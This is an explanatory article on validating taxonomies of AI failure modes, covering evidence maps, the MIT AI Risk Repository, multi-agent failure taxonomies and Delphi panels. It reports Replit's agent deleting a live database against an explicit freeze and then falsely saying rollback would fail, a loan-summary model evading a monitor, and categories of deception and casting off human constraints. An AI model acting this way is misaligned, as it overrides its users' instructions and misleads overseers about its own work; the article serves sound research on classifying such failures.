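# Validating taxonomies of AI failure modes when ground truth is scarce and experts disagree

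## What a taxonomy of AI failure modes claims and what would validate it

A taxonomy of AI failure modes classifies the ways AI systems go wrong. It consists of named categories, a definition of each, and rules for assigning cases to them. Aerospace and car manufacturers have long used a related method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which a team maps a process and lists what could fail at each step, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Most such lists for AI are recent. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of them published after 2020.

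Developers, auditors and regulators would like to use taxonomies of AI failure modes as checklists and as a shared vocabulary. Whether they should depends on how good the categories are, and testing categories is harder than writing them. The obvious test is to use the taxonomy to classify cases whose correct category is already known, then check whether the results match. Researchers call these independently established answers *ground truth*, and they have very little of it for AI failures.

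### Failure modes, incidents, causes, harms and risks

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text. He had declared a freeze on changes made without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent ran commands on the live database anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, the function that restores an earlier version, would not work, but the rollback worked when he tried it by hand.

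In the Replit case, the *incident* is the deletion of a user's production database, a single event with a date and a victim. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists it as one incident with press reports attached, including The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

A *failure mode* is a distinct, recurring way in which an AI system fails to do what it should. Lemkin's incident contains at least two: destructive action against an explicit instruction, and a false report about the state of the system. The Register also describes a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had made up, which may be a third. Lemkin wrote on 20 July that the agent had broken the freeze again, seconds after he posted about it. This is some evidence that the failure recurs, but it comes from one user in one week.

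The *cause* is whatever produced the failure, and people can look for it at several levels. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so the product had evidently let an agent doing development work reach live data. That access doesn't explain why the model issued the command. When questioned, the agent produced text about "panicking" when its queries came back empty, but the model generated that text after the event, and it isn't a measurement of what happened inside the model.

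*Harm* is the damage that follows. If the agent had run the same command on a scratch copy, the failure mode would have been the same but there would have been no harm. The rollback reduced the harm without changing the failure. *Risk* is the possibility of such an event, whether or not it later happens. Slattery and colleagues use a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, which they apply to AI as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying it. Every Replit customer with the same set-up ran this risk in June 2025, including those who never lost a file.

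A list that mixes these levels is hard to use. If "data loss", "poor access controls" and "disobeying instructions" are rival categories, Lemkin's case belongs in all three, because the first describes the harm, the second a condition that allowed it, and the third the system's behavior.

Three published taxonomies show how much approaches differ. Slattery and colleagues, a team centred on MIT, sort 1,725 risks from earlier documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Their taxonomy covers more than failure modes. It includes "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics" between developers as well as "lack of capability or robustness", and only the last of these describes an AI system failing.

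*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers teams of language-model agents working on a shared task. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults of system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. Cemri and colleagues drew these modes from 150 traces, which are step-by-step logs of what the agents did.

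*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) is organized like a psychiatric manual and describes 32 "dysfunctions" of AI. They range from Synthetic Confabulation, in which an AI fluently invents falsehoods, to Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which an AI discards human constraints as obsolete. The paper uses psychiatric language as an analogy and does not claim that machines suffer from mental illness.

In the MIT scheme, the false message about the rollback could go under "false or misleading information", which covers systems that *inadvertently* mislead, or under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", whose description mentions deception. In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, it could be Synthetic Confabulation or Covert Capability Concealment, where an AI "plays dumb". MAST is for teams of agents and may not apply. The choice within each scheme depends on why the agent produced the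 message, and neither press account establishes that.

### Why ground truth is scarce

Ground truth is harder to establish for AI failure modes than for photographs of cats and dogs, which anyone can label by looking. The reasons for this are largely unrelated, so addressing one doesn't help with the others.

**Some failures are rare or have yet to happen.** *Psychopathia Machinalis* grades AI systems by autonomy and links its most serious group of dysfunctions mainly to the top grade, which it calls hypothetical. There are no cases to check those categories against.

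Researchers can manufacture cases by simulation, at the price of putting their own judgements into the answer. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied crashes and similar upheavals in simulated economies, financial markets and social networks populated by language-model agents. They compute a risk score at each step and count an extreme event when the score passes a threshold. To find out which actions were to blame they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. They rerun the simulation with some actions kept and the others replaced by safe ones. If *v*(*S*) is the final risk when only the set of actions *S* stays in place, then the blame for an action *a* is a weighted average, over all the possible sets *S* of other actions, of

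*v*(*S* with *a*) − *v*(*S*).

In the simulated economy, most of the risk had usually built up long before the event, whereas in the market and the social network it arrived almost at once. These results depend on domain experts, who set the threshold and supplied the safe replacement actions. A different threshold would give a different set of events to explain. The method also needs a world the researcher can reset and rerun, which rules out most of the failures people care about.

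**Some failures are defined by a hidden cause or intent.** According to Fortune, Lemkin left open whether the agent had fabricated its answer about the rollback or had been unaware of the recovery options, and the message on the screen would be the same in either case.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines this problem for strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. The paper separates this from simpler kinds of deception using a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. This is conditioned deception, and the dog need not know what its owner believes. Of the three examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because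 the player bluffs for its effect on an opponent's mind.

A single observed act cannot show whether a behaviour is a plan to deceive or a learned reflex. Telling them apart requires varying the situation, for example by checking whether a dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, using rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to conceal information, or it might have learned a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, but say that knowing would take further investigation.

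They raise two further difficulties. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and a prompt meant to induce lying may instead change what the model "believes", so that its false statement is honest. They concluded in November 2025 that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to test detectors. Anyone validating a taxonomy with a "deception" category needs the same labels.

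A taxonomy can instead define the category by behaviour alone, say as a "false statement about the state of the system", and coders can then check the message against the fact that the rollback worked. But the category then no longer separates failures that need different remedies. It loses, for example, the distinction that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) draws between agents "failing incompetently", through unreliability, and agents that "fail competently" while strategically pursuing goals of their own.

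The cause of a failure can be unclear even when the complete log is available. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts read the logs of failed agent teams to identify the agent and the step responsible, then checked one another's work and discussed discrepancies until they agreed. The three annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) followed much the same process, and their final labels are unanimous. Both papers treat the agreed labels as ground truth or an approximation to it, but a procedure that ends only when annotators agree will always produce unanimous labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the experts' separate answers, which differ substantially on which step caused the failure. Labels reached by discussion may well be the best available, but a consensus is weaker than an independently established answer.

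**Some failures depend on a contested standard of correct behaviour.** In February 2024 Google's Gemini image generator responded to requests for Vikings with pictures of Black and Asian combatants. Critics accused the model of rewriting history, and Google admitted that it had "missed the mark". *Psychopathia Machinalis* uses the episode as a test case. The pictures were wrong by a standard of historical accuracy, but if generated images are supposed to show varied people, the tool did what its makers wanted and went too far. The paper describes one of its diagnoses, Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome, as "So moralistic it becomes useless/paralyzed", and applying it requires first deciding how much moral caution is right.

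The same set of test cases includes Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 began to end long conversations with a fixed line, even after harmless questions, because it had hit a safety limit. More logs would not settle whether this was a malfunction or the limit working as intended. The Replit deletion is easier to classify, since Masad himself called it "unacceptable". Much of what people want a taxonomy to cover falls between clear malfunction and intended behavior.

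### The claims that need testing

Anyone who publishes a taxonomy of AI failure modes makes several claims, usually without listing them. Evidence for one claim may be worthless for another, so calling a taxonomy "validated" is unclear unless you say which claim the evidence supports.

A taxonomy's categories are *relevant* if each describes something that belongs in the subject, and *complete* if they leave out nothing important. Completeness is always relative to a scope. MAST is based on teams of agents that share an orchestrator (a controlling program) and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that act for separate parties and keep private information from one another. It lists failure modes that have no counterpart in MAST because they arise only with separate parties, private state or a physical sandbox. Conversely, three MAST modes (step repetition,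 loss of conversation history and conversation reset) do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller gap in MAST. It matches three observed failures to the taxonomy. Two fit clearly, but the third, in which agents anchored on a midpoint as they moved towards consensus, did not map cleanly to any single entry. People who propose a new scheme have some reason to find gaps in the old one, so mappings like these are leads for an independent coder to check. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* avoids the problem by claiming less. It presents a selection of failure modes and disclaims any comprehensive catalogue.

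Categories are *distinct* if they pick out different things. Not every taxonomy claims this. Slattery and colleagues state that their domains overlap; AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both "misinformation" and "malicious actors & misuse". *Psychopathia Machinalis* predicts "comorbidity", several dysfunctions in one system. If the rules allow one category per case and two fit, coders will split between them, more because of the rule than because of carelessness.

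A taxonomy's developers cannot establish from their own coding that users apply its categories consistently. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably categorise new risks.

The most ambitious claim is that a category is *true to a real mechanism*, and authors often make it implicitly through a category's name or description. *Psychopathia Machinalis* reports that AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that writes low-level code, produced a sorting routine that turned the input 2-1-1 into 2-1-2, and attributes this to "internal subagents optimizing conflicting goals". A wrong output from a sorting routine is not evidence of subagents. Names can also mislead when people use one name for different things or different names for one thing. Slattery and colleagues point to this problem, which psychologists call jingle-jangle fallacies.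 For example, "privacy" may mean that a model does not leak its training data, or that a government does not watch its citizens.

Finally, a taxonomy can be *useful*, meaning that people who have it find, report or fix failures better than people who don't. Its categories can often be useful without identifying the mechanism. Replit's separation of databases protects customers whether the agent lost track of the freeze or overrode it, so "destructive action against instructions" is a useful category even if it covers several mechanisms. For the false rollback message, the mechanism matters more, and a category that ignores it can lead engineers to the wrong fix. Better documentation in the agent's context might help if the agent didn't know rollback was possible, but not if it was deceiving Lemkin.

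### Reliability and four kinds of validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which different people, or one person at different times, classify a case the same way. *Validity*, which has several kinds, is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a taxonomy.

- *Face validity*: the taxonomy looks right to the people who inspect it. This is a subjective impression and the weakest of the four.
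- *Content validity*: the categories cover the subject and all belong in it, usually in the judgement of experts.
- *Criterion validity*: the taxonomy agrees with an outside record, such as incident reports.
- *Construct validity*: a category picks out one real phenomenon, which behaves as the definition implies.

Shebl and colleagues tested all four kinds of validity on the same piece of work and got different results. Two hospital teams in England had listed the ways that using the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin could go wrong. To test face validity, a researcher followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks and found that the main steps she saw matched those in the teams' maps of the process.

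To check content validity, the researchers sent the results to 56 health professionals who had not taken part. Three replied. One had no further comments, one questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales, and one pointed out missing failures, such as failing to check for allergies. Three replies are weak evidence, though the omissions were real.

To test criterion validity, the researchers compared the teams' predictions with the hospitals' own incident database, which held 22 relevant incidents from three years. The two multidisciplinary teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the database, which neither team had listed. Incident databases also miss failures, because someone must notice an event and report it.

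Their test of construct validity was narrower than the term suggests, because it covered only the scoring formula and not the categories. The teams had ranked failures by multiplying scores for severity, probability and detectability. These scales are ordinal, so 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the products mean little. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point changes the first total to 256 and the second to 216. For a taxonomy of AI failures, a test of construct validity must also check whether the thing behind each label exists and behaves as described.

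The table lists each claim with the evidence it requires. A *Delphi panel* is a group of experts who answer questions anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. An *evidence map* is a table showing which kinds of evidence exist for each category and which categories have none. *Coders* are the people or models that assign cases to categories.

| Claim | What it needs | Method that can test it | A result that would count against it |
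|---|---|---|---|
| The categories are relevant | Face and content validity | Delphi panel rates each category; evidence map shows which have cases | Experts reject a category, or it has neither cases nor a credible argument |
| They are complete, within a stated scope | Content and criterion validity | Experts name omissions; coders sort incidents that the authors did not use | Many new cases fit no category |
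| They are distinct | Content and construct validity, plus reliability | Experts compare definitions; coding test shows which pairs coders confuse | Coders keep swapping the same two categories |
| People apply them consistently | Reliability | Outside coders classify the same cases independently | Agreement is little better than chance |
| They are true to real mechanisms | Construct validity | Experiments that change the supposed cause; evidence map of such experiments | The cause changes and the failure does not |
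| They are useful | Criterion validity, with users' results as the outside record | Compare people who work with and without the taxonomy | Both groups find and fix the same failures |

A Delphi panel appears only in the upper rows of the table. Experts can judge whether a category belongs and whether something is missing. Their opinions on mechanisms may also be useful, but voting on a mechanism does not test it.

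Reliability measures how far coders agree, but readers easily take a high score as proof that the coding is right. One case in the pilot test of *Psychopathia Machinalis* concerned a fault in caching software that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. Participants had to choose one of three diagnoses: the AI leaks data between user sessions, lies about its own reasoning, or hides its abilities. Any attentive reader would pick the leak, and if everyone did, agreement would be perfect without proving that the diagnosis is right.

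But the fault was in ordinary software around the model, and the framework's own definition of a pathology excludes isolated errors and simple bugs. By that definition the right answer was "none of these", which was not an option on the form. Participants also had to pick a machine disorder for another case, the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading code.

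The same could happen with the Replit message. If a rule counts any false statement by an agent about its own work as deception, ten coders who apply it correctly will all label the message as deception. Their agreement would leave it just as uncertain whether the agent deceived Lemkin.

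## Mapping the evidence behind each category

Some categories in a taxonomy of AI failure modes are based on hundreds of bug reports, and others on a single argument about systems that don't exist yet. They look alike in the finished list because each has a name and a definition. An evidence map shows the difference in a table, with categories as rows and kinds of evidence as columns.

Evidence mapping developed in environmental science, public health and international development. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) explains how to make these maps for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy. Most of its advice also applies to AI.

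Evidence maps and systematic reviews both begin with a documented search and explicit rules about what to include. In a systematic review, the reviewer then judges the quality of each study and combines the findings into an answer. A map usually shows only what evidence exists, according to White and colleagues. For example, a map might list four experiments on deceptive agents, but someone would have to review those experiments to find out whether agents deceive. *Guidelines for conducting systematic mapping studies in software engineering* (Petersen, Vakkalanka and Kuzniarz, 2015) makes the same distinction.

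*Evidence and gap maps* (Saran and White, 2018) cites a survey of health-sector evidence maps that found definitions and methods so varied that people who commission a map can't be sure what they will get. Not all teams appraise the quality of each study, and the Campbell guidance recommends appraisal but leaves it optional.

### Building a map step by step

Suppose a team wants to map the evidence for a category called "false report by an agent about its own work", which would cover the false rollback message in the Replit case. A mapping question is broad and descriptive, and Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps*, suggest wordings such as "what evidence exists concerning…?" So the team asks what evidence exists that AI agents misreport their own work, not how often or why they do so. It should write the question and the rules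 for later steps into a protocol before it searches. Khalil and colleagues report that more than 70% of the mapping reviews in their earlier survey had no protocol.

Next the team sets the rows and columns, which White and colleagues consider the most important stage. They want categories that cover the whole subject without overlapping, and a dictionary that defines each one and gives an example from a real study. If a study fits nowhere during the pilot, they would rather widen an existing category than add a new one. This is good advice for a map that people will use to find studies, but not for testing a taxonomy, because a team that stretches "false report" until every awkward case fits is no longer testing the published category. It should leave the rows as published and add one more for evidence that fits none of them.

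Fixing the rows early also guards against bias when the team identifies gaps. Campbell, Tricco and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* that without a framework, reviewers infer the gaps themselves. Reviewers planning their own study have an interest in finding that nobody has already done it.

The search should cover several databases, and the team should publish its exact search terms, because small differences in wording can greatly change the results. For the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues combined terms for AI with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard", but did not include "failure". Their main database search would have missed a taxonomy of AI failures whose title, abstract and keywords never mentioned risk, harm or hazard, though they might still have found it through a citation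 or a colleague's tip. White and colleagues also recommend following up references and looking for unfinished studies. They expect a team to screen 15,000 to 30,000 records for a map, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a typical review.

Inclusion rules determine which of those records count. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives a clear set for studying agentic workflows, in which a language model plans a task, calls tools and acts on the results over several steps. It included a paper only if the paper dealt with such a workflow, reported some kind of failure, and gave enough detail to extract at least one concrete case. It excluded methods papers with no identifiable failure. These rules suit a map of observed failures but would exclude purely theoretical papers, so a team that wants to know which categories rest on argument alone needs to include those papers too.

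For each source, a coder records which category it bears on, what kind of evidence it offers, which system it concerns and where its evidence came from. White and colleagues suggest testing the coding form on 20 to 30 studies first. They generally advise against recording the direction of results, because their maps don't display results. A map of failure modes should record it, because otherwise an experiment in which researchers tried to produce a failure and could not would appear in the same cell as one in which they succeeded.

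The finished table lists the sources in each cell. One source can appear in several cells, so adding up the cells can count it more than once, and a correct total counts each source once. White and colleagues note that when a map contains only reviews, an empty cell shows a gap in synthesis, and the underlying studies may well exist. A map of published taxonomies has a similar limit, because its gaps show what the taxonomies leave out.

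### Three grades of evidence for a failure mode

Maps in health and development usually sort studies by design, with randomised trials in one group and other designs in others. Much of the evidence on AI failures consists of bug reports, press stories and arguments, so it needs a different scheme. Three grades cover most of it:

- *Seen in deployment*: someone recorded a specific case outside a study, in a system that people were using or building, and the record shows the behaviour that the category's definition requires.
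- *Produced in an experiment*: researchers made the failure happen under conditions that they chose and reported.
- *Argued from theory*: someone gives reasons to expect the failure but has no case of it.

Separate columns for these kinds of evidence preserve information that would be lost in a single score with deployment at the top. The cause of a failure in deployment often remains unclear, as it did with the Replit deletion. In an experiment, researchers can vary the supposed cause, but the setting may be so contrived that they learn little about ordinary use. For failures of systems that nobody has built, argument may be the only evidence available.

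The table below applies the grades to four failure modes. It is based on a handful of works, not a systematic search, so "no entry" means only that none of these works contains evidence for that cell.

| Failure mode | Seen in deployment | Produced in an experiment | Argued from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse, such as calling a tool with invented arguments | 178 episodes on GitHub (Li and colleagues) | 11 records from research papers, not all necessarily experiments (Li and colleagues) | No entry |
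| Destructive action against an explicit instruction | Replit's agent, July 2025: one incident, with accounts in Fortune and The Register | No entry | No entry |
| Strategic deception | Replit's rollback message, if the agent had the right information | The loan summariser in Smith and colleagues, which may have learned only a reflex | The MIT subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals, whose description mentions deception (Slattery and colleagues) |
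| Discarding human constraints as obsolete | No entry | No entry | *Psychopathia Machinalis* |

Each occupied cell should hold the case and any doubt about it, not just a tick. Ticks alone would have shown evidence of every kind for strategic deception and made it look like the best supported of the four categories, although both of its observed cases are doubtful.

The deployment column also mixes very different kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues collected their 178 episodes from GitHub, and some of these bugs may have come up while a developer was still testing and never reached a customer. The Replit deletion did reach a customer, but it is a single event, and counting by news article would count it twice.

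### How the MIT team built its taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues mapped frameworks, not failures. Each of their 1,725 entries is a risk that someone else had already put in a list.

Their searches produced 17,288 records. They screened them with ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front. They stopped after 7,945, when relevant papers had stopped appearing, and left 9,343 unread. At one point, a paper they knew to be important was several thousand places down the queue. After they switched to a different model, both screeners reached it within two records.

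The database search supplied only 21 of the 74 documents. Another 13 came from following citations, and 40 came from suggestions by experts, most of them after the original search. More than half the map therefore depends on whom the team asked and who wrote in. The suggestions caught documents that the search had missed or that appeared later, but a team with other contacts might have ended up with a different collection.

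The team kept as closely as possible to the original wording of each risk. It counted both broad headings, such as "privacy risks", and the narrower risks beneath them, so a heading and its subheading in one framework could become two entries. Two of the 74 documents contributed no entries.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to code everything with an existing classification, revise the categories to account for what doesn't fit, and try again. They started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2022) because it was widely cited and had one of the most comprehensive sets of categories. Its six areas are discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

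Three groups of risks most often failed to fit the existing domains. Security vulnerabilities were added to privacy, and competition between developers and failures of governance were added to socioeconomic harms. Failures and limitations of AI systems themselves were placed in a new, seventh domain.

Six of the seven MIT domains recognisably come from Weidinger's framework. The seventh, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", contains much of what an engineer would call a failure mode, and was added because the starting framework had no category for it. A team that began with a classification of software faults might have distinguished many kinds of malfunction and put all the social harms in one category. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework acts as a "lens". They tried to limit its effect by coding each risk according to its author's words rather than their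 own interpretation.

They built a companion scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, in the same way. It started from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2016), which sorts dangers by when they arise and what causes them. After three rounds of revision, it classified each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each variable also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

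The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries, or 87%, in the 24 subdomains of the main taxonomy. The rest lacked detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. The 87% figure does not show that the taxonomy is complete, because the team revised the categories until it could code all the relevant risks. Evidence of completeness would have to come from risks the team had not seen when it drew up the categories. One person coded each entry, with discussion where needed, and put a risk that spanned several subdomains in the most relevant one.

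The map's most useful finding is that each framework covers, on average, eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. An auditor who uses one published framework as a checklist will probably miss most of what other authors consider a risk. The 24 subdomains have since become a standard list, and 272 experts rated them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

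### What papers and GitHub each contributed

The October 2026 taxonomy by Li and colleagues at the University of Birmingham draws on 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub. An episode is one occurrence of one fault, with its symptoms, its context and, if known, its cause or fix.

They first gave each failure in the papers a provisional label. They then merged labels that described the same mechanism and split labels that covered failures with different causes or repairs. This produced a first codebook, which they tried out on GitHub.

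The GitHub search returned about 7,000 hits. Removing duplicates, ordinary software bugs and records with too little context left 995 bug reports and code changes, of which 467 contained at least one real failure of an agentic workflow. A language model that had not seen the taxonomy split each of these 467 records into separate faults, and the researchers checked the splits by hand. They set aside faults that matched no category, and added a new category only if several GitHub records showed the same mechanism. After each change, they rechecked the earlier records.

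The finished taxonomy has 65 types of failure in 16 families. The two streams contributed very different things to it, as the counts for seven types show. An API lets one program call another.

| Type of failure in Li and colleagues | Records from papers (of 397) | Episodes from GitHub (of 1,196) |
|---|---|---|
| External API or tool fails | 11 | 315 |
| Agent misuses a tool | 11 | 178 |
| Badly formatted input | 0 | 65 |
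| Unsafe code execution | 2 | 62 |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 34 | 12 |
| Planning failure | 32 | 8 |
| Failure to generalise | 17 | 1 |

Researchers write about planning, perception and learning, while developers report broken tools. In the GitHub episodes, 77.3% of failures occurred while the agent was carrying out its task, compared with 30.7% in the papers. Failures that originated in the model and its training made up 30.2% of the records from papers and 6.0% of the episodes. The most striking difference is in badly formatted input, which had 65 examples from GitHub and none from the research literature.

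None of this shows that planning failures are rare in practice. A developer sees a tool call crash, but the bad plan that led to it may not appear in the bug report. Li and colleagues describe the contrast as a difference in visibility and do not treat their counts as estimates of how common each failure is.

Their search terms may have contributed too. Terms such as "timeout", "crash", "loop" and "wrong tool" mostly describe things that go wrong while a program is running. The researchers checked whether the result held across four groups of queries, and failures during execution made up between 51% and 89% of the episodes in each. But those groups differed mainly in the name for the system, such as "agentic AI" or "agentic workflow", so the check is weaker evidence of what different words for the symptoms would have found.

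Li and colleagues attribute 568 of the 1,196 GitHub episodes to causes outside the agent, such as an external service that was down. An engineer who has to get the product working again needs those episodes in the taxonomy. Someone studying how AI systems misbehave may not want them, and would have to remove nearly half the GitHub evidence before using the counts. They are easy to remove because the taxonomy records the source of each failure separately from its type.

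Finally, the team froze the taxonomy and repeated its literature search for July 2025 to September 2026. It found 12 eligible studies containing 69 failures, and 68 fitted an existing type. The exception was a case of "context collapse". This result is better evidence of coverage than the fit of the original records, since nobody had adjusted the categories to suit the new failures. But the new cases all came from papers, and the GitHub searches ended in August 2025 at the latest, so the check doesn't test whether the categories still cover what developers report. The 65 types also include general codes for failures whose details are unclear, which makes a fit easier.

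### Copied categories, empty cells and rival maps

If 40 frameworks list misinformation as a risk of AI, 40 authors may have observed it independently, or one may have observed it and the other 39 read about it. Framework authors read each other's work, as they should. The MIT collection includes the Weidinger taxonomy and two closely related papers, so a category common to all three counts three times. Slattery and colleagues also found 13 documents through citations, so these are connected to others in the set. They excluded documents that merely discussed earlier frameworks, which removes the most obvious repetition, but this rule can't remove a category that an author took from an older list and put into a new one.

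Studies of real events also overlap. White and colleagues mention a single Canadian housing trial that accounts for about 20 of the studies in a map of homelessness research. Reviewers can correct for this with a tedious but simple method. They trace each entry through its author's sources to the original case or argument, then count each original once. An entry that leads back only to another framework adds nothing to the count.

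Li and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap to allow for records that came from the same source. Of their 467 GitHub items, 301 yielded more than one episode, so a single careless or fussy programmer could account for several records. The researchers repeatedly drew whole code repositories and whole papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two streams each time to see how much it varied. For the share of failures during execution, the difference was 46.6 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from 39.1 to 53.6, hardly wider than the 39.4 to 53.2 they got by treating every record as independent. So no small group of repositories produced the contrast. The bootstrap can't detect a bias across all of GitHub, such as a tendency for users to report crashes but not bad plans.

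Empty cells are harder to interpret than full ones. The failure may not happen, or it may happen unnoticed. People may also have noticed it but not published, or published something that the search missed or a coder put in another category. Only 7% of the frameworks in the MIT map mention risks from several AI systems interacting. Slattery and colleagues attribute this to most frameworks concentrating on language models and not yet covering agents, though it could also suggest that such risks are minor.

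A map can narrow down why a cell is empty if it records how hard anyone looked for the failure. Ten experiments that tried to produce a failure and could not are far more informative than no attempts at all, so the map should distinguish the two. Incident databases can help fill the deployment column, but incidents used to develop the taxonomy can't later serve as an independent test of it.

Two competent teams may also map the same literature differently. *On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2013) compares two mapping studies of software product line testing that were conducted independently. The maps differed in which papers they included and in how they classified the papers they shared. The paper concludes that nobody should take the reliability of such studies for granted.

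*How reliable are systematic reviews in empirical software engineering?* reports more agreement. Two teams reviewed the same narrow question about estimating the cost of software and reached similar answers, although they worked in different ways. They had similar experience and had agreed on the question beforehand, whereas the mapping teams shared a topic but not a question. Mapping AI failure modes is usually closer to the mapping teams' situation, because the subject is broad, the vocabulary is unsettled and the categories overlap.

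Even one team can get two answers from the same material. Li and colleagues took a random sample of 50 of their GitHub episodes and counted how many the multi-agent taxonomy MAST could not express. They counted 33 when they matched whole types of failure in their own taxonomy to modes in MAST, and 39 when they inspected the episodes individually. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. A team that wants others to rely on its map should have a second group search and code at least a sample without seeing the first group's results, and publish the disagreements with the table.

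## Running a Delphi panel on a taxonomy

A Delphi panel collects experts' judgements by anonymous questionnaire, so nobody has to contradict an eminent colleague in person. Experts can judge whether a definition is clear, whether two categories are really one, and whether engineers keep running into a failure that nobody has written up. An evidence map can't show these things because it covers only what people have recorded about each category.

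Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method as "a series of intensive questionnaires interspersed with controlled feedback" (quoted in Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024, *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*). They developed it with Nicholas Rescher early in the Cold War at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. They wanted to forecast how technology would affect warfare but had no established laws to calculate from. The name refers to the Greek oracle, and the inventors disliked it because it sounded occult.

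Feedback is useful only if the experts can then change their answers, so a Delphi needs at least two rounds. Niederberger and colleagues cite a survey whose authors called it a Delphi although it had only one round. Anyone who reads that a Delphi panel validated a taxonomy should check that the panel voted at least twice.

### From recruitment to reporting

Two teams documented their own Delphi panels in unusual detail because they were writing guidelines on how to report such studies. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, by Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), provides a checklist for medical studies that use any formal consensus method. DELPHISTAR, by Niederberger and colleagues, covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Neither project concerned AI, but a team testing a taxonomy can copy many of their methods.

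Before recruiting anyone, the team should write down who qualifies as an expert, how many rounds it plans and what will count as consensus. Gattrell and colleagues registered their project nine months before the panel's first vote. They found no agreed standard for panel size, though 20 to 30 people is common. They aimed for about 40 so that 20 would remain if half dropped out. They invited 133 people, and 72 accepted. To limit bias, nobody on the project's steering committee sat on the panel. People who develop a taxonomy should stay off their panel too.

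In the original Delphi design, experts answer the first round in their own words, and the researchers turn the answers into items for the panel to rate. To look for gaps in a taxonomy of agent failures, a team could ask panellists, before showing them any categories, to describe failures they have seen or expect to see. It would then try to place each failure in the taxonomy and list those that fit no category.

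Next, the panellists rate the categories. Gattrell and colleagues offered five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Niederberger and colleagues used a seven-point scale and added "cannot evaluate this item". A panel on AI failures needs that option because an expert on chatbots may know nothing about teams of agents. Without it, the results would not distinguish forced guesses from informed opinions.

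The wording of items affects their ratings. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, review experiments on this as well as 287 Delphi studies. They cite advice to keep items under about 25 words and a finding that long or abstract statements draw more moderate ratings. Definitions of failure modes tend to be both, so it helps to print the definition first, with an example, and then ask a short question about it. The order of questions can also change the answers, so the team should shuffle the categories for each panellist.

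After each round the team sends out the results. Gattrell and colleagues gave their panel the percentage of votes for each option, the relevant anonymous comments and a table of changes in wording. Niederberger and colleagues also showed each expert their own previous answers. The comments matter most when the subject is a taxonomy, because experts can learn from them why others disagree, and not just that they do, which is all they could learn from an average rating. For example, an expert who rated "false report by an agent about its own work" as perfectly clear might reconsider after reading that a colleague can't tell whether it covers an agent that was misinformed by a faulty tool.

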